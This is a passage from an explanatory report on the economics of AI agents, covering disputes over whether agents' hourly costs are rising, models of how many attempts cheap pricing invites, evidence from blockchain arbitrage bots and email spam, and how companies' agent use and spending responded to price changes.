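The cost at the sweet spot varied a hundredfold across models, while their horizons varied only about fifteenfold. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord took this as "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, part of the growth in METR's horizons came from increases in spending that could not continue, and practical use of agents would increasingly lag behind what they could do in tests.

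Ord acknowledged that the correlation was weak and based on few models. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, an older and expensive model, so Ord warned that their true costs might be several times lower. The most alarming figures come from those same models. Some curves jumped at the end because a model had not submitted its answer until its budget ran out, and Ord admitted that the definition of saturation was somewhat arbitrary.

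He also did not plot hourly cost against release date, so the range from $0.40 to $40 compares different models and does not show a rise over time. Grok 4, which came out a few months after o3, shares the lowest rate with Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model.

### What individual runs cost

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's published data on individual runs reached the opposite conclusion. It multiplied the tokens in each run by the model's price on OpenRouter, then divided the result by what a person would have cost for the same task. On tasks that each model had completed successfully and that were about as long as its time horizon, recent leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for an engineer, that would be $3.60 for a task that takes a person an hour. The percentage showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

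According to the reanalysis, the difference comes from how Ord's chart handles spending. Each amount on the chart's cost axis is a spending cap that applies to every task, and a run that reaches the cap before finishing counts as a failure. METR calculates the horizon from results on tasks of many lengths, including some much longer than the horizon. For a model to show a horizon of 1.6 hours, the cap has to be high enough to pay for some successes on four-hour tasks. Ord then divides that cap by 1.6 hours, as though the model had spent all of it on a 1.6-hour task.

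GPT-5 is the clearest case. Its successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but on the chart it needs a cap of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Dividing $10 by 1.6 hours gives over $6 an hour, whereas dividing $1.29 by an hour and a half gives 86 cents an hour. Across the models in the reanalysis, Ord's approach overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, and an error that varies so much between models can easily create or hide a trend.

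This criticism seems right. Ord wanted to find what a task at the horizon costs, but the chart shows the limit needed to get the model's full performance across all tasks. A cautious buyer might care about that limit, but most runs stay well below it.

The reanalysis also tested whether progress depended on high spending. For each model, it estimated the chance of success at each task length and the chance that a successful run would cost less than a set fraction of the human cost. It multiplied the two to find the longest task that the model had an even chance of completing within the limit. This affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was no limit or a limit of a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. The tightest limit ruled out some expensive models, but others met it and the trend continued.

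Gundlach and colleagues offer some independent support from benchmarks. They compared how fast record-setting models improved with the rate of improvement after adjusting for the cost of running the test. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, the record-setters improved only 12% faster than the cost-adjusted rate, so higher spending explains little of that progress. On GPQA Diamond, the science exam, they improved 48% faster. The software comparison includes only five record-setting models.

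The 3% figure is less reliable than the flat trend because it counts only successes, and an agent probably succeeds most often on the tasks of a given length that are cheap for it. The reanalysis also found that the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. Its author attributes this to the same effect, since models pass so few long tasks that only the easy ones remain in the sample. Adding failed attempts raised the ratio noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive. It made little difference for most other models and produced no upward trend.

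Failed attempts could greatly increase the cost of a completed task. Suppose a successful attempt costs 3% of the human price, half of all attempts fail, and a failure costs five times as much as a success, or 15% of the human price. On average there is one failure for every success, so each completed task costs 18% of the human price, not counting the time people spend checking the work. That is six times the cost of the successful attempt alone, but still well below the cost of a person.

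METR's records give only a total number of tokens for each run, so the reanalysis averaged the input and output prices, which assumes equal quantities of each. The 50-call run above contains over a hundred input tokens for every output token, and most of the input could come from the cache. If METR's totals include input tokens each time they are reread, averaging would overstate the cost of long runs, which would strengthen the case against a rise in hourly cost. The approximation was reasonable when checked against a few runs with known costs.

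The bill for agents can grow rapidly even if the hourly rate stays flat. If the horizon doubles every three months, a task at the horizon will be sixteen times as long after a year, and will cost sixteen times as much if an hour's work still costs the same. Costs will therefore climb for someone who gives agents the longest tasks they can manage, but should not for someone who keeps giving them the same task.

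### What happens after an ability is new

Jean-Stanislas Denain, replying to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026, accepted much of the argument about new abilities. Harder tasks often need more steps, and nobody can spread their cost over other users. But every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis cannot show how the price of an ability changes once smaller models acquire it.

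Denain's main evidence came from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. The number of tokens fell faster than the cost, the reverse of the pattern at the frontier.

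He estimated very roughly that prices generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would cut the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. He also gave reasons why the decline might slow. Below some size, a model may not make a good general agent, however well it is trained. Distilled models also tend to be brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

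Later prices mostly support him. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts Luna's cost per task at about 6% of what the leading models cost a year earlier for comparable performance. That seventeenfold fall already includes any change in the number of tokens per task. OpenAI was advertising a price cut, though, and had a strong incentive to choose a flattering comparison. The fall on Anthropic's price list is smaller but easy to check. Anthropic rates Opus 5.5 as equal to its Claude Fable 5.1 on most work. The uncached 50-call run costs $30.75 at Fable 5.1's prices and $12.30 at Opus 5.5's, if both models need the same number of calls.

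Even the top of the range became cheaper in late 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists input and output prices a fifth below the $10 and $50 of the weaker Fable 5.1, so the same run would cost $24.60. A new leading model therefore doesn't always have higher prices, although the price list doesn't show how many tokens Fable 5.2 uses on a given task.

A small improvement over an already high score can still be very expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research and development tasks in June and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score, 0.790, at an average of $89.90 per task. That was about 2% higher than GPT-5.5's score of 0.772, but more than five times its cost of $16.50. LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower but cost only about $4 per task.

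Ord is right that an ability can be expensive when it first appears, and that getting a model's best performance can cost many times as much as getting close to it. But his evidence for an exponential rise in hourly cost looks weak when checked against METR's individual runs. Denain's claim about existing abilities is better supported, though the yearly rate for long agent tasks remains uncertain. Cost may therefore limit agents' most ambitious uses for a while, but it gives steadily less protection against anything a cheap model can already do. $10 buys six complete 50-call runs on Opus 5.5 if caching works and less than one if it doesn't, but it buys sixteen on Luna even without caching.

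## What happens to automated activity when each attempt becomes nearly free?

When attempts get cheaper, people make more of them, and economic theory predicts fairly exactly how many more. AI agents are too new to test these predictions well. Trading bots on low-fee blockchains are a better test, because their attempts have cost a small fraction of a cent for years and leave a public record even when they fail.

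### The lowest chance worth paying for

Suppose an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings a gain of *V* if it succeeds. It is worth making if

*pV* > *c*

so the lowest chance worth paying for is *c*/*V*. For a $100 prize, that is one in 200 when an attempt costs 50 cents and one in 2,500 when it costs 4 cents. The dubious security report described earlier had a one-in-a-thousand chance, which is why it became worth sending once the price fell.

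This threshold falls in proportion to the price, but the number of attempts may not rise at the same rate. The increase depends on how many opportunities lie between the old threshold and the new one. A company that already runs agents on every task with a decent chance of success may find little to add after a price cut. If a company has many untried tasks with a low chance of success, its number of attempts can rise as fast as the price falls, or faster.

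The rule assumes that whoever decides to make an attempt sees its price and pays it, which isn't true of a user on a flat-rate subscription. It also assumes that whoever decides can estimate *p* and cares only about the average result, which fits a business making thousands of attempts better than a person making one.

### Many attempts at one prize

Now suppose that only one attempt can win, as when a company rewards only the first person to report a flaw. If *N* equally good attempts compete for a prize worth *V*, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning and is worth *V*/*N* on average. People keep adding attempts as long as this exceeds the cost of an attempt, *c*, so the number rises to about *V*/*c*. A $10 prize draws about 100 attempts at 10 cents each and about 10,000 at a tenth of a cent each.

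The total spent is $10 in both cases, even though activity has grown a hundredfold. Competitors together spend as much as the prize is worth, so on average nobody makes a profit. Because total spending doesn't change, only the people who have to deal with the attempts would notice the increase.

*Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) proves a more exact version. At least two players compete for an opportunity worth *V* that appears at a random moment, and they learn of it only after the round ends. Each can act as often as they like, at a cost of *c* per action, and the first to act after the opportunity appears wins it. If all players follow the same strategy and none can gain by changing it, the expected number of actions is between *V*/*c* − 1 and *V*/*c*, and every player's expected profit is zero.

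Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, reach the lower figure by a shorter route. If *S* attempts and one opportunity fall in random order, the opportunity has *S* + 1 possible positions, from before the first attempt to after the last. Someone captures it in every position except the final one, so each attempt earns *V*/(*S* + 1) on average. Further attempts stop paying when

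*V*/(*S* + 1) = *c*, which gives *S* = *V*/*c* − 1

For the $10 prize at 10 cents, *S* is 99.

Low prices lead to this many attempts only where people compete. A player without rivals could act once, at the end of the round, and be certain to win the prize. But even one rival raises the total to about *V*/*c*, since the two bounds differ by only one attempt, however many players there are. A price cut should therefore have a much larger effect where agents chase the same reward than where each works on its own user's task.

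The result depends on strong assumptions. The players are identical, only cost stops anyone from making another attempt, and the prize keeps its value however many people try for it. In an online summary of *Timing Games*, the researchers leave the case of unequal players open but expect those who value the prize most to keep some profit.

The cost also has to include everything an attempt requires. For example, some systems limit how many requests each participant can send, so anyone who wants to send more must pay for extra connections. If the fee fell to zero, costs like that would determine how many attempts people made.

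### When to give up

The same reasoning applies to how long an agent should keep trying. A run should continue as long as the next step's chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, covers the cost of the step. Suppose success is worth $20, and an agent that has not yet succeeded has a chance of 0.1/*t* at step *t*, or 10% at the first step, 5% at the second and 1% at the tenth. Step *t* then has an expected value of $2/*t*. At 25 cents a step, the average cost of a call to Claude Opus 5.5 in the uncached run described earlier, the agent should stop after 8 steps. At 1.25 cents, the cost on GPT-5.6 Luna, it should stop after 160.

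The longer run takes twenty times as many steps but raises the chance of success only from 24% to 44%. A failed run costs $2 either way, and the user has no reason to object. But a website that the agent queries at every step receives 160 requests instead of 8.

How much longer runs become depends on how quickly the chance of success falls. If it starts at 10% and shrinks by a tenth with every step, the lower price moves the stopping point only from step 20 to step 49. If it never falls, a run worth starting is worth continuing until it succeeds, at either price. Uncached calls also cost more as a run goes on, which narrows the gap between the models. At the actual cost of each call in the earlier example, the 0.1/*t* run would stop after 13 steps on Opus and 68 on Luna, making the cheaper run about five times as long instead of twenty.

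The rule covers only the next step, so it fails when the chance of success rises later. For example, an agent that has to read a whole program before it can fix anything would give up too soon if it judged each page separately.

### Trading bots that search blind

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, which a network of computers extends in batches called blocks. On some blockchains, people trade digital tokens through exchanges that run as programs on the blockchain. When a token's price differs slightly between two of these exchanges, a trader can profit by buying on one and selling on the other, which is called arbitrage.

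Every blockchain transaction incurs a fee for the computing it uses, which is measured in units called gas. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, arbitrage bots generally find a price gap first and then send one transaction to exploit it. Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, has much lower fees and keeps pending transactions private. By the time a bot can see a price gap there, a rival has probably taken it, so many bots send transactions without first finding a gap. Each transaction checks prices on a list of exchanges when it runs and trades if it finds a gap. If it finds none, it ends without trading, but the fee is still charged. Mazorra and colleagues designed their game to model this practice.

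Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) examines one such bot on Base. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is profit that depends on the order of transactions.) In one successful trade, the bot earned $0.12 and paid $0.02 in fees. It also made about 350 failed attempts for every success, and the $0.02 doesn't include their cost. If that trade was typical, the bot would lose money if failures cost more than about 0.03 cents each. With failures included, each success used about 132 million units of gas, roughly 650 times what a simple arbitrage trade needs.

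Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base's throughput rose from 15 million to about 26 million units of gas a second. Ordinary use stayed at roughly 12 million, so bots used almost all the added capacity. This fits the *V*/*c* result, because spare capacity lowers fees, and lower fees make more attempts worthwhile. Base also reported more spam when its capacity exceeded ordinary demand. After February, ordinary use began to grow with capacity again, at about the time speculative trading declined, leaving smaller prizes for bots.

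Flashbots had an interest in presenting the problem as severe, since it was developing an auction to replace blind searching. Wang and colleagues estimate a smaller share over a longer period, with bots taking about half of the capacity Base added between March 2024 and early 2025. Bots still responded more strongly to capacity than other users did. In 912 days of data, a 1% rise in Base's capacity target went with a 1.64% rise in the gas these bots used.

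Flashbots also traced more than 80% of this activity on Base to two operators. The *V*/*c* result holds even with only two competitors.

Other networks fit the theory less well. In *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025) found that, of the arbitrage bots' transactions that reached an exchange, 95.8% ended in a trade on Ethereum, 52.6% on Arbitrum, 12% on Optimism and 6.3% on Base. Arbitrum had a minimum fee that applied whatever the demand, and its bots failed far less often than those on Optimism or Base. But bots on Optimism paid even less than those on Base and still failed less often. The networks also differ in how they order transactions and how often they publish blocks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of price.

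### Which bots make the failed attempts

Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, collected 21.4 million successful arbitrage trades on Base from June 2025 to February 2026, along with 986 million failed attempts by the same 4,365 bots. They took up to 50 successful trades per bot per week, almost 360,000 in total, and examined what the bot had done before trading. Some bots arrived with a trade already chosen, and others checked prices only on the exchanges they then used. Wu and Öz classed a bot as searching by repeated attempts if it also checked exchanges it didn't use.

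Bots that searched by repeated attempts made 23% of the successful trades but 95% of the failed attempts, which Wu and Öz call spam. These bots failed roughly 190 times for each success, compared with about three times for the other bots, and used about a fifth of all the gas on Base. Even though attempts were nearly free, bots with a more targeted approach still made most of the successful trades.

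These figures may understate the waste, since a bot that never succeeded would not appear in the data. They also rely on the assumption that a bot's failed attempts worked the same way as its successful trades that week.

### Fewer bots, as many attempts

Base made two changes during this period that help separate the effect of price from other causes. The first, on 7 July 2025, changed how it orders transactions by dividing each two-second block into slices of a fifth of a second. The early slices have less room, so a heavy transaction that checks dozens of exchanges often misses them, and a lighter one takes the opportunity first.

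Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after it. The number of bots searching by repeated attempts fell from 782 to 157, but their total failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million, because the average bot made over four times as many. The bots that left had typically checked prices 57 times before a trade, while those that stayed cut their checks from 39 to 12. The new ordering rule therefore favoured attempts with fewer price checks.

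This is close to what the *V*/*c* result implies, because removing competitors doesn't reduce the number of attempts if the prizes and the cost of trying stay the same. The evidence is hard to interpret, since the number of these bots was already falling before July. Gas spent on failed attempts also dropped sharply in mid-August, when a few very active bots stopped or cut back.

### The Base fee floor

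The second change was a minimum fee, which began on 4 December 2025 at 200,000 wei per unit of gas, according to Base's list of configuration changes. (A wei is a billionth of a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency.) Base then raised the minimum in four steps, reaching 5 million wei on 19 February 2026. Assuming a round price of $2,000 per ether, a typical failed attempt using 73,000 units of gas would have cost at least 0.003 cents in December and 0.07 cents by the end of February.

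Over this period, bots that searched by repeated attempts fell from 22% of active bots to 8.4%. Wu and Öz conclude that the floor drove out those whose trades were too small or too rare to pay for their failed attempts. Within a week of the floor's introduction, 27 of the 42 such bots were gone. Those 27 had traded 27 cents' worth of tokens per attempt. The 15 that stayed had traded 36 cents' worth before the floor and 87 cents' worth after it. Unlike the new ordering rule, the floor didn't reduce the work done in each attempt, and the typical number of price checks before a trade rose from 14 to 21.

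The evidence that the floor selected for higher returns is weaker than these figures make it look. The number of these bots fell only from 42 to 35 over the whole period, so their share shrank mostly because other kinds of bot multiplied. Turnover was also high, with 22 new ones appearing in the week after the floor came in. At the final step, the 18 bots that left had traded $1.61 per attempt, while the 15 that stayed had traded 46 cents. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if the floor selected for higher returns, although trading volume is only a rough guide to profit and a few large bots can dominate it.

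Wang and colleagues measured the gas used by spam before and after each step. If the floor were the whole cost of an attempt and the prizes stayed the same, multiplying the floor by 2.5 would cut spam by 60%, and doubling it would cut spam by half.

| New floor, in wei | Spam predicted by *V*/*c* | Spam observed | Other use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (4 December) | No earlier floor | −40% | +9% |
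| 500,000 (18 December) | −60% | −55% | +19% |
| 1 million (22 January) | −50% | +104% | −6% |
| 2 million (2 February) | −50% | +48% | −6% |
| 5 million (19 February) | −60% | −20% | −3% |

The close match on 18 December is partly luck, because the value of arbitrage trades on Base nearly halved at about the same time. The increases in January and February coincided with a wave of new tokens, which created more price gaps to exploit. Over the whole period, spam fell from 27% of Base's gas to about 10%, and from March to June 2026 it was mostly below 10%. That is a large reduction, but a 25-fold rise in the floor would have reduced spam much more if nothing else had affected the cost of an attempt or the prizes. Bots also pay extra fees for an earlier place in the block, so the floor is only part of what an attempt costs them.

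The pattern was similar but weaker on Arbitrum, which doubled its own fee floor in January 2026. Over the next 90 days, spam fell by 23% and other use by 16%.

A rise in potential profits can easily outweigh the price of an attempt. In September 2025, before Base had a fee floor, the launch of two tokens raised the number of bots searching by repeated attempts from 30–50 a week to 220. Over four weeks, 504 such bots made 147 million failed attempts, and 464 of them appeared at no other time. The smaller wave of early 2026 attracted only 64 bots, and established bots did most of the trading. Wu and Öz take this as a sign that the floor deterred newcomers, although the smaller opportunity may also have deterred them.

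### One sale in 12 million emails

Email spam shows how low response rates can fall when sending costs almost nothing. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites and counted the visitors. The 347.6 million emails advertising a pharmacy, of which about 83 million reached a mail server, led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails sent. Advertisements sent by post drew a response from about 2% of recipients but cost at least 25 cents each.

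Kanich and colleagues apply the threshold above, under which a campaign is profitable if the chance that a message leads to a sale, times the profit on that sale, exceeds the cost of delivering the message. They cite an estimate that spam delivery cost under $80 per million messages. At $80, delivery would have cost almost $1,000 per sale, more than the likely profit on a pharmacy order, so the senders probably paid far less. Storm ran on other people's computers, whose owners unknowingly bore part of the cost.

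Filters lowered each message's chance of success, but spammers responded by sending more, for a total of over 120 billion messages a day by one estimate. Charging senders for each message, or requiring their computers to do a calculation first (the idea behind proof-of-work), would directly raise *c*, the sender's cost per message.

### Where AI agents differ

An attempt by an agent still costs far more than an attempt by one of these bots, which are simple scripts. A failed attempt cost the bot that Flashbots examined at most about 0.03 cents, while the cached 50-call run on GPT-5.6 Luna costs 11 cents. A 12-cent prize that draws hundreds of blind attempts from bots would justify at most one such run. If the price of the run fell thirteenfold a year, it would match the bot's cost in a little over two years. At the 4.7-fold rate that Roodman and Bye found for older abilities, that would take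 nearly four years. An agent can reach that cost much sooner by writing a script once and having it make the attempts.

The prizes differ too. Trading bots on Base compete for the same price gaps, which pay out automatically and are worth as much after 10,000 failed attempts as after ten. Agents do many different tasks, often without a rival, so the simple threshold describes them better than *V*/*c* does. When agents compete, one good attempt may beat a hundred poor ones, so users have a reason to spend more on each one. Those who receive the attempts can also reduce the prize. When curl's maintainers stopped paying for security reports, *V* fell to zero for anyone who only wanted the money.

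Bots are probably more sensitive to price than agents are. A bot's owner pays every fee and can program the bot to weigh that fee against the expected profit. An employee whose company pays for the agents may never see the price, so agent use could change less than the theory predicts when prices rise or fall.

Base can also charge for every attempt its bots make, whether it fails or succeeds, because all attempts pass through one operator, which keeps the money. Nobody has that power over agents in general. A benefits office or a volunteer maintainer usually can't charge for what agents send. A model provider that set a minimum price would lose customers to cheaper rivals, and some users would run an open model on their own computers.

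## Has price in fact limited how much agents run?

Price has limited AI agents mostly by changing which models people use and how economically they run agents. There is much less evidence that anyone ran fewer agents because of cost. Many people who run agents have never had to pay extra for an additional action.

### OpenClaw on a flat rate

OpenClaw runs agents continuously and gives an AI model a lasting memory, a set of tools and access to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. By early March it had 247,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). The program is free, but the model behind it usually isn't, and many users paid for the model through a Claude subscription.

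A flat-rate plan charges a fixed monthly fee, so until users reach the usage limit, a task is worth running even if it has only a tiny chance of success. An agent that checks for cheaper flights every five minutes makes 288 times as many checks as one that checks once a day, but the monthly fee is the same if both stay within the limit.

Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, estimated that Claude subscriptions gave agent users 15 to 30 times as much computing as the same money would buy at metered prices. On that estimate, a $20 plan covered $300 to $600 of use a month and a $200 plan covered $3,000 to $6,000. The Next Web says, without giving a source, that one OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing a day. Few subscribers can have used that much for long, since even the $200 plan would have covered only $100 to $200 a day.

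Anthropic ended this arrangement for OpenClaw on 4 April 2026 and planned to do the same for other outside tools. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open-source software. Both motives are plausible, since Anthropic was short of capacity but left Claude Code on the flat rate.

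Anthropic softened the switch to metered billing with a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid use. Some users reported that their costs rose 10- to 50-fold, which roughly matches Zed's estimate of the lost subsidy.

In May, Anthropic partly reversed course, announcing that from 15 June each subscription would include a separate monthly credit for outside agent tools. The credit would be worth $20, $100 or $200 depending on the plan, with usage charged at full metered rates. At the current prices of Claude Opus 5.5, $20 pays for about 12 of the cached 50-call runs described earlier. Once the credit ran out, the agent's requests would fail until the next month unless the subscriber had agreed to pay for more. This is a stricter limit than price alone, because if the owner does nothing, the agent stops instead of running up a large bill.

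Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that many replies to Anthropic's announcement were hostile, and that some people said they were switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI encouraged them by offering new business customers two months of free use. After the April change, Axios had reported that others were looking into running models on their own computers. Zed pointed out an easier option: running Claude Code itself in a terminal window, where it still drew on the ordinary subscription.

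No public figures show how much OpenClaw's users ran their agents before and after these changes. The Next Web gives an unsourced estimate of 135,000 copies running at the time of the April announcement, but there is no later count to compare it with. OpenClaw therefore shows that people will leave agents running all day when each action is free, but not how many of those agents stopped once users were charged per action. Users had enough ways to avoid the charges that the number could be small.

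### Company budgets that ran out

Businesses have faced metered billing more directly. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a future in which intelligence is a utility and "people buy it from us on a meter" (Fortune, 2026). By then metered billing was already causing problems for some customers.

The Information reported in April that Uber had used up its annual AI budget within a few months, largely because of Claude Code. "The budget I thought I would need is blown away already," said its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga. Uber had encouraged engineers to use AI as much as possible and ranked them on leaderboards by how much they used. ServiceNow, a business software company, also spent its annual budget early.

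Uber's agents kept running after the company used up its yearly budget for AI tools. Uber set a monthly limit of $1,500 on employees' token spending in agentic coding software, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. But in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, Uber engineer Medisetty (2026) reports that weekly agent requests in August were 9.4 times their February level, and that total AI spending had been roughly stable since April.

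Medisetty also writes that Uber wanted to avoid strict caps. Its engineers get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager can approve a higher tier, so the tiers mainly restrain engineers who don't ask for more. The $1,500 limit may have been one of these tiers, or Uber may have relaxed it by August.

Uber kept its bill steady by making each request cheaper. It made a less expensive model the default for subagents and medium reasoning the default for ordinary work. When a session's record reaches 400,000 tokens, the software now shortens it, even if the model could handle a million. Engineers also wrote scripts that process data outside the model. In one test, an agent that fetched 50 rows from a wide database table used 1.43 million tokens when the results went through the model and 900 tokens when a script handled them.

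Some of these changes shortened the runs. With the model held constant, Uber's cost per session fell by 52% from its June peak, while its cost per request fell by at most 34% over the same period. If both figures cover the same sessions, sessions must have averaged at least a quarter fewer requests. One reason may be a searchable map of Uber's code and data, which reduces how much agents have to search. In Uber's example, an agent with the map found the right table in 38 seconds, while one without it searched for 20 minutes, started two subagents and gave a wrong answer.

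A large bill made Uber's agents less persistent, but only because engineers spent months finding the waste. A smaller organisation or a single user probably wouldn't do that work. Uber put the savings towards more agent use, so total activity still rose.

### Flat spending and rising use

Ramp sees a similar pattern across American businesses. The businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose thirteenfold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). ("Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible.) Growth then slowed abruptly, and in August and September 2026 spending stayed flat while token use kept rising. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that this had never happened before.

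Spending rose again in October, by 1.65%. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens fell 21% over roughly the same month. If both figures apply to the same customers, they bought about 29% more tokens (1.0165/0.79) for almost the same money.

Fixed budgets would produce this result, since the same money buys more tokens after every price cut. Companies may instead have run out of worthwhile tasks, in which case price no longer limits them and further cuts should do little to increase use. The continued growth in use favours the first explanation. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) acknowledges that August's figures may also reflect summer holidays.

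Even so, few of these companies can have badly needed more tokens. Businesses still put 69.5% of their October spending into the most capable models, although cheaper ones would have given them many more tokens for the same money. Nagle and Yue (2025) found a similar preference for expensive models among OpenRouter's customers. On a tight budget, these customers would switch to a cheaper model before they ran fewer agents.

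Cheaper models may also be opening up new kinds of work. Customer support's share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because support teams were deploying chatbots. Kharazian expects fast, cheap models to do well in this kind of work. If so, part of the growth comes from tasks that weren't worth their cost a year earlier. But better models and sales campaigns could have had the same effect.

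Token counts also exaggerate the growth in what agents do. By the earlier formula, an agent that makes 100 calls reads about 3.7 times as many tokens as one that makes 50, so businesses could use several times as many tokens without starting any extra runs. Uber's count of requests is a better guide to activity. Over the same six months, its number of weekly users grew sevenfold, so requests per user rose by only about a third. Most of the increase came from more people using agents, and price was unlikely to deter them while the company was paying.

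### How much more a company could use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a researcher would reach Uber's monthly limit of $1,500 in five hours of an eight-hour day. The $2,400 is also two and a half times the cost of a software engineer for eight hours at Ord's figure of $120 an hour.

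| Group | AI spending per person per month |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's median researcher, at list prices | about $50,000 |
| Top 1% of businesses on Ramp | $10,200 |
| Top 10% of businesses on Ramp | $801 |
| Median business on Ramp | $16.32 |

(The first row assumes 21 working days. The others are Kharazian's October medians per employee, including staff who never use AI.)

OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. It bears the cost of the computing and gives up whatever a customer would have paid for the same capacity. Its researchers also have unusually valuable tasks for agents, such as improving the product. Most companies would not want $50,000 of AI per person even if it cost them a tenth as much. But the gap makes it unlikely that use is near its natural limit, at least in technical work. If prices fell thirteenfold, the same $2,400 of daily use would cost $185, which many more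 employers could justify.

### Estimates of price elasticity

Price elasticity measures how strongly use responds to price. If a 10% price cut raises use by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5 and total spending falls. If the same cut raises use by 20%, the elasticity is 2 and spending rises.

When the price falls and elasticity is 1, use grows just enough to keep total spending the same. If elasticity is above 1, total spending rises. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. If the price falls by a factor of *f* and the elasticity *ε* stays constant, use rises by a factor of *f* to the power *ε*.

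| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | a tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | about a third |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.11 | 13 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

The figure of 1.11 is the preferred estimate of Demirer and colleagues, who used data from OpenRouter. They compared prices and use across companies hosting the same open model on the same day, because better models cost more and also attract more customers, which would distort a comparison between models. They also adjusted for differences in speed and for lasting differences between hosts, such as reputation. A host whose price was 1% lower had about 1.1% more use.

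That estimate mostly measures customers moving from one host to another, which adds nothing to the total number of agent actions. Demirer and colleagues expect the whole market's elasticity to be substantially smaller, at least in the short run. Part of the measured response is automatic, because OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper hosts without a customer's decision. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, or between 5 and 35 times as much use after a tenfold price fall.

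Use could respond more to price in the longer run, because companies take time to find new uses for cheap AI. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a brief from the consultancy Bain, which found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while use grew by 450%. Taken at face value, those figures imply an elasticity of about 2.5. But coding agents improved a great deal in the same year, and companies would have used more of them even at constant prices.

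### A discount that worked almost too well

A large, sudden price cut gives better evidence than a gradual decline because less else changes at the same time. OpenRouter offered two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price from 27 July to 14 August 2026. Three days into the offer, OpenAI also cut its prices, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. OpenAI attributed the cuts to more efficient serving, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), though it also faced pressure from cheap Chinese models. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at full price, so it is a useful comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened.

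| Model | Price for most of the discount | Daily tokens | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% of the original | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% of the original | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | unchanged | 1.1 times | none |

The last column applies the constant-elasticity formula to OpenRouter's figures. The result almost certainly overstates the effect of price on total use. Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' share. Someone who switches an existing agent to Luna pays less for the same work, which doesn't increase total use.

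Some of Terra and Luna's new tokens were probably additional use, though, rather than use taken from rivals. A competitor can lose share while its own volume grows, and most of the leading developers' models processed more tokens during the discount than before it, although Anthropic's did not. How many of the new tokens were additional depends on how much the rivals would have grown without the discount.

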